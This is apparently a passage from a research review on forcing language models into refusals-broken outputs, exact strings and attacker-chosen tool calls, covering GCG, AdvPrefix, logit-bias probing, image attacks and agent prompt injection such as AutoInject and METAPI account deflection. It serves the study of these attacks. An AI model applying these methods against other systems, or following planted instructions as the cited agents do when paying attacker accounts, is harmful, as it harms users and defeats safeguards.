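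The two accounts fit together fairly well. If whether a model refuses is largely determined at the markers just before its reply, the effect should appear first in the opening words, where safety training has changed the model's output the most.

The claim that there is a *single* direction has not held up. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, and found several that work independently, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that are too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same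 effect on how often it refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. For someone trying to get harmful answers, the original finding remains largely true in practice.

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent harmfulness in its activations. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal separate in some layers, with the same structure in five model families, and suggested that certain jailbreaks suppress only the refusal direction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

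### When the opening leads nowhere

A model can produce the affirmative opening and still not help. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a reply that promises to help and then immediately says "I cannot". Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual "Sure, here is" target on four models, using 50 highly harmful requests, and labelled the 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but nearly always gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. One model, asked how to plant a bomb on a plane, gave advice on growing "explosive seeds".

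A better search wouldn't have solved this. When GCG reached a lower loss, outright refusals became rarer, but useless answers became more common and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Even when Zhu and colleagues prefilled the exact opening, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, the failure rate remained high. Their success rates are much lower than the 56% Zou and colleagues found for single requests on Llama-2, partly because Zhu and colleagues chose harsher requests and didn't count empty or sarcastic answers as successes.

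They also found that the fixed wording made the search harder than necessary. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the loss and made more attacks succeed.

AdvPrefix, which Zhu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, chooses the opening to suit the model and the request. Uncensored models, typically safety-trained ones that someone has since retrained to comply with harmful requests, first write many candidate openings. The method then scores each candidate on how often the target model, prefilled with it, goes on to give a complete and relevant answer, and on how probable the opening is before any search. These scores often conflict, because a longer opening makes such an answer more likely but is harder to force, so the method uses a weighted combination. It can also target four openings at once, in which case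 the model need only produce one of them.

These are the success rates for GCG with a 20-token suffix:

| Model | "Sure, here is" | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

With a 40-token suffix, the rate for Llama-3 rose from 16.4% to 70.0%. The paper's headline increase, from 14% to 80%, comes from a version where GCG generates the entire prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Zhu and colleagues used the same automated judge to choose the openings and to score the attacks, which could inflate the results, but the improvements were also clear with three other judges. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

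Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models specifically against "Sure, here is" and that this protection didn't extend to other openings. An attacker who is breaking a refusal can respond by targeting a different opening, an option the invoice thief lacks because money sent to any other address wouldn't reach the thief.

### Attacks that force no string

Many ways of breaking a refusal don't use a target string. Li and colleagues tested 56 jailbreak techniques on their open models and found role-play among the most effective, alongside GCG and prompt injection. Other techniques spread a request over several messages or disguise it in a code. PAIR, an automated method, uses a second language model to write and revise prompts in ordinary English until one works. It doesn't need access to the target model's weights.

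On older models, this more convenient attack succeeded less often. In a comparison that Arditi and colleagues cite, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to Llama-2 7B and 58.0% of requests to Qwen 7B, compared with 34.5% and 79.5% for GCG. A set of jailbreaks written by people succeeded on 0.1% and 28.4%. But those prompts were fixed in advance, and a person who can adapt does better. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the team's suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5. Nearly all of them then worked, many after a change as small as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions.

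Some attacks leave the prompt alone and change only how the reply is sampled. Qi and colleagues tried various decoding settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as different temperatures, and got harmful answers to 54.9% of their requests. They attribute this to shallow training too, since a random choice among the first few tokens can be enough to avoid the usual refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the first words will be.

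## Forcing an exact string: methods and measured difficulty

An attacker who needs an exact string has to make the model produce every token correctly. Small uncertainties therefore add up, even though they would hardly matter to someone breaking a refusal.

If a prompt raises the probability of each token in a 16-token target to 0.9, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 writes the whole string about 19% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 85% of the time. For the longest strings in AdvBench, which have 44 tokens, the rates are about 1% and 64%.

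For greedy decoding to produce the target string, every target token must rank first given the tokens before it, but the margin doesn't matter. Suppose one prompt gives each of the 16 target tokens a probability of 0.4 and its closest rival 0.35. Greedy decoding produces the string every time, while sampling produces it about once in 2.3 million tries. A second prompt gives 15 of the tokens a probability of 0.999, but gives the remaining token 0.45 and its rival 0.5. Sampling then produces the string about 44% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. The token-forcing loss is 14.7 for the first prompt and 0.8 for the second, so a search that minimises the loss would choose the second, even though it fails under greedy decoding.

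GCG, which swaps prompt tokens one at a time, works as before, except that its target is the full string instead of an affirmative opening. To score a candidate prompt, the attacker measures the probability of each target token after supplying the ones before it. The score therefore improves when the twelfth token becomes more likely, even if the model would get the first one wrong. If the attacker could see only whether the model produced the whole string, the search would have no guidance until it had already succeeded.

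### The first comparison

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested the same search methods, including GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt, on both halves of AdvBench, using the first 100 strings and the first 100 forbidden requests. Each search could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps.

| Model and method | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
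| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

With GCG, forcing an exact string was somewhat harder than breaking a refusal on Vicuna and no harder on Llama-2. With AutoPrompt, it was much harder on both models. Two even weaker methods never produced an exact string, though they broke a few refusals on Vicuna. An unfinished search often breaks a refusal but seldom forces an exact string, as expected from the arithmetic. Much of the difficulty of forcing exact strings in 2023 therefore came from weak search methods.

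In the string test, the search chose the user's whole message of 20 tokens, whereas in the refusal test the 20 tokens followed a forbidden request. The string search therefore had no openly harmful request to overcome, which probably helped most on Llama-2, the more cautious model. This difference makes forcing a string look easier than it is. But a string counted only if it matched exactly, while a refusal counted as broken if the model made "a reasonable attempt" to comply, which is a matter of judgement. Zhu and colleagues later measured far lower success rates for GCG with harsher requests and stricter scoring. The looser scoring makes refusals look easier to break, so the two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions.

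An attacker can use one suffix to break refusals on many requests, but needs a new search for each exact string they want the model to output.

### Searching without the weights

GCG needs the model's gradients, so an attacker can't run it directly on a commercial model. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) got around this by using a different model to shortlist promising swaps, which is the only step where GCG needs gradients.

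Their search keeps the 128 best prompts. Each round, it generates about 8,000 variants of the best one, each with a random single-token change, and scores them on Mistral 7B, a small open model running on the attacker's own computer. It sends only the 32 most promising variants to the commercial model and uses that model's loss to decide which to keep.

Measuring that loss took some ingenuity, because OpenAI's service reported probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens at each step, and the target token was often not among them. But the service also let users add a bias, b, to any token's score. Hayase and colleagues used it to push the target token into the top five, read the inflated probability p′, and recovered the true one:

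p = p′ / (eᵇ(1 − p′) + p′)

For example, if a bias of 10 raises a token's reported probability to 0.5, its true probability is about 0.000045. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the service so that the bias no longer affected the reported probabilities. A slower workaround still existed that May.

The researchers tried to force GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to output each of 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, using 20-token prompts and greedy decoding. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings when spending at most 10 cents on each, and on 86.0% when spending at most 20 cents. For strings of 20 tokens or fewer, the rate was 97.9%. About 90% of the successful prompts worked again on a second run. The rest failed because the service didn't always give the same output for the same input, even at temperature zero.

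Hayase and colleagues began each search with a prompt that repeated the target string as many times as 20 tokens allowed. For 161 of the strings, or 28%, this prompt already produced the target, so no search was necessary. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is built to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a phrase repeated several times is the same phrase again. The repetition also gave the search a good start on many other strings. When the researchers began from random tokens instead, they forced only 2 of the first 20.

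How impressive the 79.6% is depends on whether the attacker can write the string openly in the prompt, where the model can repeat it. An attacker who has to hide the string, perhaps because a filter blocks a known web address, should expect a success rate closer to the 2 in 20, at least at this budget.

Hayase and colleagues also tested whether AutoDAN, an effective jailbreaking method that evolves readable prompts, could force exact strings. They gave it the same loss as their own search. On Vicuna-7B, one version of AutoDAN forced 1 of the 574 strings and another forced none, while their own method, which used a copy of Vicuna-7B to draw up its shortlists, forced 79.1%. AutoDAN ran for the equivalent of about 128 rounds, while their method could run for up to 500, so the shorter search may explain some of the difference. But a gap this large suggests that rewriting a persuasive paragraph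 gives little control over individual words of the reply.

In a further test on Vicuna-7B, the researchers dropped both the gradients and the helper model, and their search was still about 30% more efficient than the original GCG. It tried one random swap at each position, then concentrated on the position where a swap had helped most. But the attacker needs some measure of progress, and many services now return only text.

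Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, measure progress from the model's text alone. They show the model under attack two versions of an input, ask which is more likely to achieve the attacker's goal, and keep the one it picks. Asking for a score out of 100 didn't work because the open model they checked nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, but its comparisons agreed fairly well with its actual probabilities. The method succeeded at jailbreaks and at triggering actions such as sending an email, but they didn't test it on exact strings. It may not carry over, because forcing a string takes many small improvements and their model's comparisons were least reliable when two inputs were nearly equal.

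### Longer targets need longer prompts

Hayase and colleagues' search failed mainly on long targets. It nearly always succeeded when the target was shorter than the 20-token prompt, but its success rate fell steeply for longer targets. The researchers retried the 39 failed strings of more than 20 tokens with a 40-token prompt and a budget raised to two dollars. All 39 succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

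There are two possible explanations. A prompt shorter than the target can't hold even one copy of it, so repeating the target gives a poor starting point. A short prompt may also have too few possible token combinations to pick out one long string. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because a 40-token prompt solves both problems.

Geiping and colleagues used strings of digits to examine how prompt length relates to target length. Their 256-token prompt forced Llama-2-7b-chat to reply with a chosen 15-digit sequence every time. When they varied both lengths, longer targets needed longer prompts, and the prompt may have to grow faster than the target. They were cautious about this because results varied widely between searches at random, and a better search might produce a different curve.

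The prompt doesn't have to resemble the target. In one test, the user asks the model to translate a passage of Chinese, and the model replies with a web address instead. The search could use only Chinese characters, and the passage it produced is gibberish, but a user who can't read Chinese couldn't tell. The attack worked even with an address that was new to the model. Forcing a set response was harder with prompts made only of emoji or only of invisible characters.

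When the search could use any characters, it often copied parts of the target text into the prompt. Geiping and colleagues set up a chatbot for a car dealer, told it repeatedly never to give refunds, and searched for 64 tokens that would make it promise one in a fixed wording. The attack succeeded every time on the small Llama-2 model. The resulting prompts are full of misspelt and broken pieces of the promise, including the words for a refund and for bank details. When the search could use only punctuation and other symbols, the average overlap with the target fell to about 10%. A prompt for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model reached 41%.

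Fort found that fixing one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of input, across models differing in size by a factor of a hundred. If the prompt and the target use the same vocabulary, each random target token would then take 16 to 25 prompt tokens. A 15-digit number carries about 50 bits, so if each prompt token carries 15 bits, forcing the number would take roughly 50 to 80 prompt tokens, well within Geiping and colleagues' 256 tokens.

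A prompt that includes the target once and asks the model to repeat it needs far fewer tokens than Fort's ratio suggests, little more than one for each token of the target. The ratio therefore can't be a minimum for every kind of prompt. It is better read as the number of prompt tokens needed per target token to push a model towards a string without using anything the model has learned to do, such as following an instruction.

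Some researchers have tried to work out which outputs are possible at all, using methods from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), one of the first such papers, studies the "reachable set", the outputs that some prompt of a given length could produce from a given starting text. It reports that prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make a model choose the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time, and could reach the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. Each target was a single token, so these figures don't carry over to whole strings. The paper also found that an output can be reachable even if its initial probability is low, which agrees with what people find when they force random digits.

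The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a theoretical bound for self-attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. The bound rises in proportion to prompt length, so a longer prompt makes more outputs reachable.

*GenCtrl* (2026) finds current models "seldom controllable on simple tasks", but its standard is much stricter. It counts a model as controllable only if every output in a set is reachable from every starting state. A model could fail this test and still be easy to force into writing one web address. The paper also leaves aside how to choose an input that produces a particular result, which is what an attacker has to do.

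Geiping and colleagues cite a more worrying theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which shows that, under certain assumptions, any behaviour with a probability above zero can be triggered by some sufficiently long prompt. Nearly every string meets that condition under ordinary sampling. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding the prompt or an estimate of the computation required, and the experiments suggest that most of the difficulty is in the search.

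### Images remove the gap

Bailey and colleagues compared text and image attacks on LLaVA and got very different results. To make an attack image, they started from an ordinary picture and adjusted its colour values by following the gradient of the loss. They summed the loss over many user instructions so that the same image would work whatever the user asked. For the exact-string attack, they trained on 52,000 instructions and tested on 1,000 others.

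The image attacks had three goals: making the model output a fixed sentence containing a web address, making it output an email command with the user's own words copied into it, and jailbreaking it. A text attack, used for comparison, added 32 tokens found with GCG after the user's input. In the table, the limit on an image is the most that any colour value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

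| Attack | Exact sentence | Filled template | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Image, limit 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, limit 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, limit 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

With text, breaking a refusal was much easier than forcing either kind of exact output. With images, the difference disappeared or reversed.

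The text result is lower than the 88% that Zou and colleagues got on Vicuna, but the percentages measure different things. Zou and colleagues counted how many strings they could force using a separate message for each, while Bailey and colleagues counted how many user inputs a single attack worked on. Their 32 tokens had to produce the same sentence whether the user had asked for a recipe or a poem.

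The 13.5% also understates what the text attack achieved. In most responses, the model wrote the target sentence correctly but then added extra tokens, which counted as a failure. The web address was in the middle of the sentence, so it usually came out intact. The text attack would have scored well over half if the output had only needed to contain the target. The 0% for the email command is harder to attribute to strict scoring, because the model wrote pieces of the template but didn't fill it in properly. A stray token at the end of a command may also stop it from running, while a person reading a chat reply might not mind one.

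GCG may not have been the strongest text attack, either. When Bailey and colleagues told LLaVA in plain words that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome, it answered as if this were true every time. They don't report a success rate for a written instruction to reply with the exact sentence.

Images suit such a search better than text because an attacker can change a colour value slightly, and the gradient is a much better guide for small changes than for swapping whole tokens.

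An image also gives the attacker far more bits to control. The images in this experiment had about 50,000 pixels, each with three colour values. Even when each value can change by at most 4, it has nine possible settings, or about 3.2 bits. That comes to some 475,000 bits for the image, compared with about 480 for the 32 text tokens. Fort found that a bit of input controls about the same amount of output whether the attacker changes tokens or the model's internal activations, which are continuous like an image. By controlling the activations of just one token, Fort could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output. This suggests that images are stronger mainly because they offer so many more bits.

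The attack becomes less reliable when the attacker controls only part of the image. With a fixed square covering 7% of the image, the model still produced the exact sentence 95% of the time, but it filled in the template correctly only 4% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size the template failed every time. Making the model copy a user's words into a fixed command, without knowing those words in advance, is evidently harder than making it write the same sentence for everyone.

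Jailbreak success fell from 90% to 64% when the limit was removed. Bailey and colleagues suspect that images optimized without the limit made the model produce the compliant opening used in training, but no answer after it. An attack that forces an exact string can't fail this way, because the loss targets the same string the attacker wants. This makes exact forcing the more straightforward problem once the search is powerful enough.

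More recent vision models have the same weakness. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a single frame that an attacker pastes onto the images a model receives. The frame forces a different exact sentence depending on what the image shows, so a driving system might get one order at a junction and another at a roundabout. On Qwen2.5-VL, it worked 93% of the time with two target sentences, 77% with three, 61% with four and 66% with five.

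Li, Li and colleagues also describe a limit. If two nearly identical images have to lead to different sentences, the frame must turn a tiny difference in the input into a large one inside the model. The image encoder can amplify differences only so far, and when the attack needs more than that, no frame will work. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an exact guarantee. They tested their frames only with full access to the models and not on real cameras.

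### Readable prompts and better searches

Text attacks have improved considerably since 2023. GCG's prompts look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect, and each one requires a new search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, the "investigator", to write the prompts. Given a target string, it writes a prompt in fairly ordinary English that should make another model produce the string.

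The training makes use of the fact that it is easy to get a model's reply to a prompt but hard to find a prompt that produces a given reply. The researchers first collected many prompts, recorded the target model's replies, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. This taught it to write prompts on roughly the right subject, but not to force exact wording. They then had it write several prompts for each target string, measured which made the string most likely, and trained it to prefer those.

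Against Llama-3.1 8B with greedy decoding, the finished investigator forced 98.8% of the 574 harmful strings with prompts of at most 128 tokens. It also broke all 50 refusals. For each task, it wrote 25 candidates and submitted the one that gave the target output the highest probability, so an attacker using this method would need access to the model's probabilities. GCG's figures of 57% and 56% come from a different model and a different selection of strings and requests, and Li, Chowdhury and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, the investigator's success rates on both tasks are close to 100%, so a gap between the two goals is no longer visible on this model.

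The investigator first learned to ask the model to repeat the target. The researchers considered this a valid but dull solution, so in later rounds they penalised prompts resembling those it had already found. It then learned to write the beginning of a passage that the target would naturally complete, or to list topics and summaries that led up to it. Each of these versions also forced more than 95% of the strings. Asking for a copy is therefore convenient but not essential, at least when the target is an ordinary English sentence that some earlier text could plausibly lead to.

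*Claudini* (2026) uses random target strings because no text naturally leads up to them, so the task tests the search itself and not the attacker's knowledge of language. Each target is ten tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the attacker gets a 15-token prompt and a fixed amount of computation. AI coding agents tried to invent better search methods for this task. An agent studied the results of 33 existing methods, wrote a new one as a program, ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next attempt.

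The agents improved the searches. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with targets the agents hadn't seen, the strongest published method had an average loss of 4.02. Automatically tuning the published methods' settings lowered the best result to 2.45. A method written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and one by another model, Kimi K2.6, reached 0.24. The results are given as losses, not as how often the model produced the exact string, so they can't be compared with the success rates above. But even a rough reading of them is hard to reconcile with Fort's ratio, which would require 160 to 250 prompt tokens where these searches had 15.

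The agents had few new ideas and mostly combined parts of existing methods and adjusted their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Human researchers could have found the better methods some time earlier, so the success rates from 2023 and 2024 probably understate what a determined attacker could have done at the time. The new searches also worked on a model hardened against prompt injection, although the agents had developed them on other models.

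Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a simpler method, which was to start the search with the ten-token target already in the 15-token prompt. This gave a loss of 0.04, the lowest of any method. The researchers wanted better searches rather than a way to avoid searching, so they reasonably told it to stop and left the result out of their main comparison. An attacker would have no reason to avoid this trick, and Hayase and colleagues had relied on much the same one two years earlier.

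### When exactness makes the attack harder

No experiment so far has varied only how exact the output must be. Bailey and colleagues come closest, but they scored strings with a program and jailbreaks by hand. Still, the results agree on several conditions.

Forcing an exact string is hard if the attacker can use only text, can't include the target in it, and has a limited budget. The clearest evidence is Hayase and colleagues' 2 successes in 20 from a random start. It is also hard if one piece of text has to work whatever else the model is reading, as in Bailey and colleagues' test. Someone planting instructions in a stranger's inbox can face both conditions, because they usually don't know what the user will ask and may want to keep a suspicious address out of sight.

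Aiming for a fixed string can hinder an attack that doesn't need one. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026) studies jailbreaks in which one language model writes prompts to attack another. The attacking model's instructions, taken from an earlier method, included the goal of getting a reply that began with a set affirmative sentence. Some attacking models focused heavily on this goal, often pasting the sentence into their prompts. When the researchers deleted the sentence from the instructions, success rates rose by 1 to 17 percentage points, to between 97% and 100%, and the attacks needed 14% to 39% fewer queries.

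Exactness adds little or no difficulty if the attacker can include the target in the prompt or use an image. A search can also succeed often if it uses the model's probabilities and the prompt is at least as long as the target, though most of the evidence for this comes from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and from GPT-3.5. None of these studies used text search to force exact strings on a model comparable to today's best.

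The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. A user breaking a refusal can read each reply and try again, while a thief who plants text in an email normally gets one reading per victim and may never see the output. If the prompt gives each of the string's 16 tokens a probability of 0.9, the thief will fail with about four victims in five. But if the thief sends the same email to ten people whose assistants sample independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one assistant writes the string exactly.

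## Tool calls: when the model supplies the exactness itself

An attacker who wants a particular tool call can treat it as a target string and search for a prompt that makes the model write it, token by token. The attacker can also describe the job in ordinary words, including details such as the address or account number, and plant the description where the agent will read it. If the agent takes on the job, it writes the call in the right format and copies in the details.

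In the earlier banking example, forcing a random ten-digit account number that the agent had never seen took about 33 bits. If a thief writes the number into an email that the agent reads, the chance of the right call has three factors:

P(right call) = P(agent takes on the job) × P(right tool and format, given that it does) × P(right number, given both)

If these are 0.05, 0.98 and 0.98, their product is about 0.048, or 4.4 bits of surprisal, and 4.3 of those bits come from the first factor. The model's training and list of tools supply the format, and the model can copy the number from the email. The thief mainly has to get the agent to take on the job.

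Targeting the exact text of one call also wastes effort, because many versions of a call do the same thing. If the agent is equally likely to write any of eight working versions, one particular version is an eighth as likely as the whole set, so searching for it alone makes the target three bits harder to reach. These numbers are invented, but several groups have now attacked working agents, and their results allow a rough check.

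### Two searches in a simulated workplace

Hofer and colleagues compared a search over tokens with a search in plain language on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces in which a program checks what the agent did. They took five user tasks and four attacker tasks from each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack) and combined them into 80 pairs. While working on the user's task, the agent comes across the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email.

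The token search used GCG to find 15 tokens to put before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 to put after it. The statement itself didn't change, so any address in it stayed readable, and even GCG didn't have to force an address the model had never seen.

The plain-language search used TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which doesn't need the agent's weights. GPT-5 wrote several candidate texts, the agent read them, and GPT-5-mini scored each response from 1 to 10. GPT-5 then rewrote the most promising texts.

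Each method came in two versions. One tailored the text to a single pair of tasks, and the other produced a universal wrapper meant to work around any goal. These are the average success rates on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Method | Tailored to one pair | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |

TAP was also faster than GCG. A tailored search took about 0.6 hours instead of 1.5, and a universal search took 2.4 hours instead of 21.9. But TAP depended on a capable model to write the texts. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the universal rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

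The simplest attack, a one-sentence statement of the goal with no search or optimised tokens, worked about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. When it worked, a small model turned that sentence into a working call with the right arguments.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Universal TAP had the highest average success rate, at 4.7%, but it succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. Each attempt was a new search followed by six runs, so the attacker had more than four chances. The tailored texts averaged almost the same, 4.5%, but succeeded on only about 14% of the pairs, because they worked fairly reliably on a few tasks rather than occasionally on many, as the universal texts did.

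The two models were also vulnerable to different attacks. Texts that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first try, whereas GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like part of that task, such as payment details on a bill or a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. In one run, GPT-5 said that the account number on a planted bill didn't look standard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the number. More often it asked for further details, which stopped attacks that relied on the agent acting alone.

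Hofer and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies often report success rates above 80%, and attribute the lower rates here partly to the need for specific calls with precise arguments. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exactness, because a jailbreaker's request is usually the only one in the conversation, while planted text competes with the user's request.

### What the search should aim at

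Hofer and colleagues used GCG to target a sentence in which the agent agrees to the task, rather than the literal JSON call. On a reduced set of tasks, attacks targeting the sentence succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for those targeting the literal call. The gap was smaller in the share of task pairs where the attack succeeded at least once, 35% compared with 30%.

The sentence included more than "Sure". In the published example of a successful attack, the agent's reply repeats the message to send, the recipient's address and the subject line. By then the model has already copied the exact arguments once, and it only has to copy them again into the call. The search still had a precise target, but it was something a person might plausibly say, and the search left the punctuation to the model.

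A second test replaced GCG's gradients with random choices. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard one about 25%. Hayase and colleagues had also forced exact strings from Vicuna without gradients, so this result probably reflects a weakness of GCG more than anything special about tool calls. The position of the tokens also mattered. On the office tasks, putting them on both sides of the goal worked about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when they all came before it and 3% when they all came after.

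### Learning from attacks that all fail

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue that compliance is a poor proxy for a correct tool call. An agent can agree to a request and then email the wrong person, so a search that rewards agreement may optimize for the wrong thing. They wanted to reward the call itself, but this is difficult because a call is either right or wrong, and most early attempts are wrong.

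The AutoInject method trains a small language model to write text that goes after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. It uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of texts and learns from those that score above the group's average. If every text fails, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing, a problem researchers call sparse reward.

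AutoInject gets around this by comparing failures. It keeps the best text found so far and asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each new text is more likely to succeed. GPT-4o-mini reasons about the two texts and then answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the probability it gives to 1 becomes a score. Two texts that both fail might get 0.3 and 0.7, and the writer can learn from the difference. The full reward is:

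R = α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task completed) + γ × (comparison score)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The comparison matters most early, when successes are rare. For each pair of tasks, AutoInject tries up to 260 texts and stops early if one achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's.

Chen and colleagues tested it on four commercial models, using the full set of 949 AgentDojo pairs for all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested only on 144 banking pairs and through a service with an extra filter:

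| Model | Best handwritten attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 47.97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 11.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.69% | 12.59% |

The handwritten attacks were fixed templates, so part of the improvement over them comes from having up to 260 tries. Someone who plants one email in a stranger's inbox doesn't get that many tries. The attacker also has to find out whether each attempt worked and, for the full reward, whether the user's task succeeded. Chen and colleagues accept that outside a test environment, it is a strong assumption that the attacker can find out whether the user's task succeeded.

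On the banking tasks, the full method succeeded 36.57% of the time against GPT-5-nano, compared with 25.00% without the comparisons and 17.36% with neither comparisons nor training. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the full method reached 97.69%, but generating many texts and keeping the best already reached 90.51%. The sparse reward is therefore a serious obstacle only when the agent is hard to attack, since a model with no training for the job soon finds a text that makes an easy target produce the exact call.

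### Is compliance a poor proxy?

The two papers share an author, Florian Tramèr. Both found that GCG adapts badly to agents, that readable text works better, and that agents are hard to attack if they ask before acting. They seem to disagree about compliance, since Hofer and colleagues had more success targeting an agreeing sentence than targeting the tool call.

Much of the disagreement disappears once compliance is defined more precisely. The example Chen and colleagues give, a generic "Sure, I can help with that", leaves open what the agent will do next, while a sentence that names the recipient and the message leaves very little undecided. Chen and colleagues have a good case against using the generic reply as a target, but Hofer and colleagues were using something closer to the specific sentence.

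There is some evidence that willingness isn't enough. TAP's scoring model scored only the agent's first response and was instructed to reward clear intent. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of the attacks it rated as successful failed AgentDojo's check. Some of these were no doubt scoring mistakes, but in others the agent probably tried to do the task and got it wrong. Even if every failure was of the second kind, such errors would only about halve the attacker's chances, a difference of about one bit. On GPT-5, about seven in ten of the attacks rated as successful failed the check, perhaps because that model so often stopped to ask a question.

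AutoInject's comparisons don't use tool calls either. AutoInject gives GPT-4o-mini the attacker's goal, the user's task and the two texts, and has it judge which text is more likely to work. Exactness matters only in the final check on what the agent did. In practice, both TAP and AutoInject search for persuasive text and leave the agent to write the call.

The results don't show that AutoInject is the stronger attack. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues report 42.5% for AutoInject and 36.6% for TAP. But 36.6% is the rate Hofer and colleagues got with GPT-5-mini as the writer, and with GPT-5 they reached about 45%. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates its best texts, reached 40.0%. AutoInject led the evolutionary search more clearly on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks, with 36.57% against 13.9%. It also used a much smaller writer than GPT-5 for these results.

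### Changing one argument

An agent that is already about to make a payment will write nearly all of the call without an attacker's help, so the attacker only needs to get it to use a different account number. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this action deflection and contrasts it with action injection, in which the agent does something the user's task never required.

They converted three existing tests of how useful agents are into attacks. The tests cover everyday apps such as email and payments, customer service for deliveries and travel, and command-line work. An automated system analyzed how an agent normally carried out each task, found text that an outsider could have written, and chose a harmful goal. A language model then wrote the planted text and revised it for up to 12 rounds. This produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks.

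Wang and colleagues also counted a goal as an attack only if it went beyond what the text's owner had a right to decide. A company that sends a bill is entitled to set the amount, but not to redirect someone else's payment, so an agent that pays a higher bill has not necessarily fallen for an attack.

When success depended on a tool call, the agent had to request the right tool with every required argument. The grader counted the right tool with a wrong argument as a failure, but reported these cases separately. It was a little lenient in other ways, since it ignored capitalization, accepted the required value inside longer text, and didn't require the call to succeed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent and no defence, the attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time on the everyday apps, 45.9% in customer service and 44.4% at the command line.

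On the everyday apps, deflection succeeded more often than injection. This fits the surprisal account, because a deflected call already has the right tool and most of the right arguments. But there were only 15 injection attacks on these apps. A language model told to be strict graded most of them, while a program graded all the deflections, which may explain some of the difference in success rates.

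In one customer-service case, a simulated customer asked an agent to have a noodle dish delivered to the hospital department where the customer worked. The attackers had hidden a false address correction in a product's name. The agent ordered the dish to the attackers' address, even after the customer had questioned the change.

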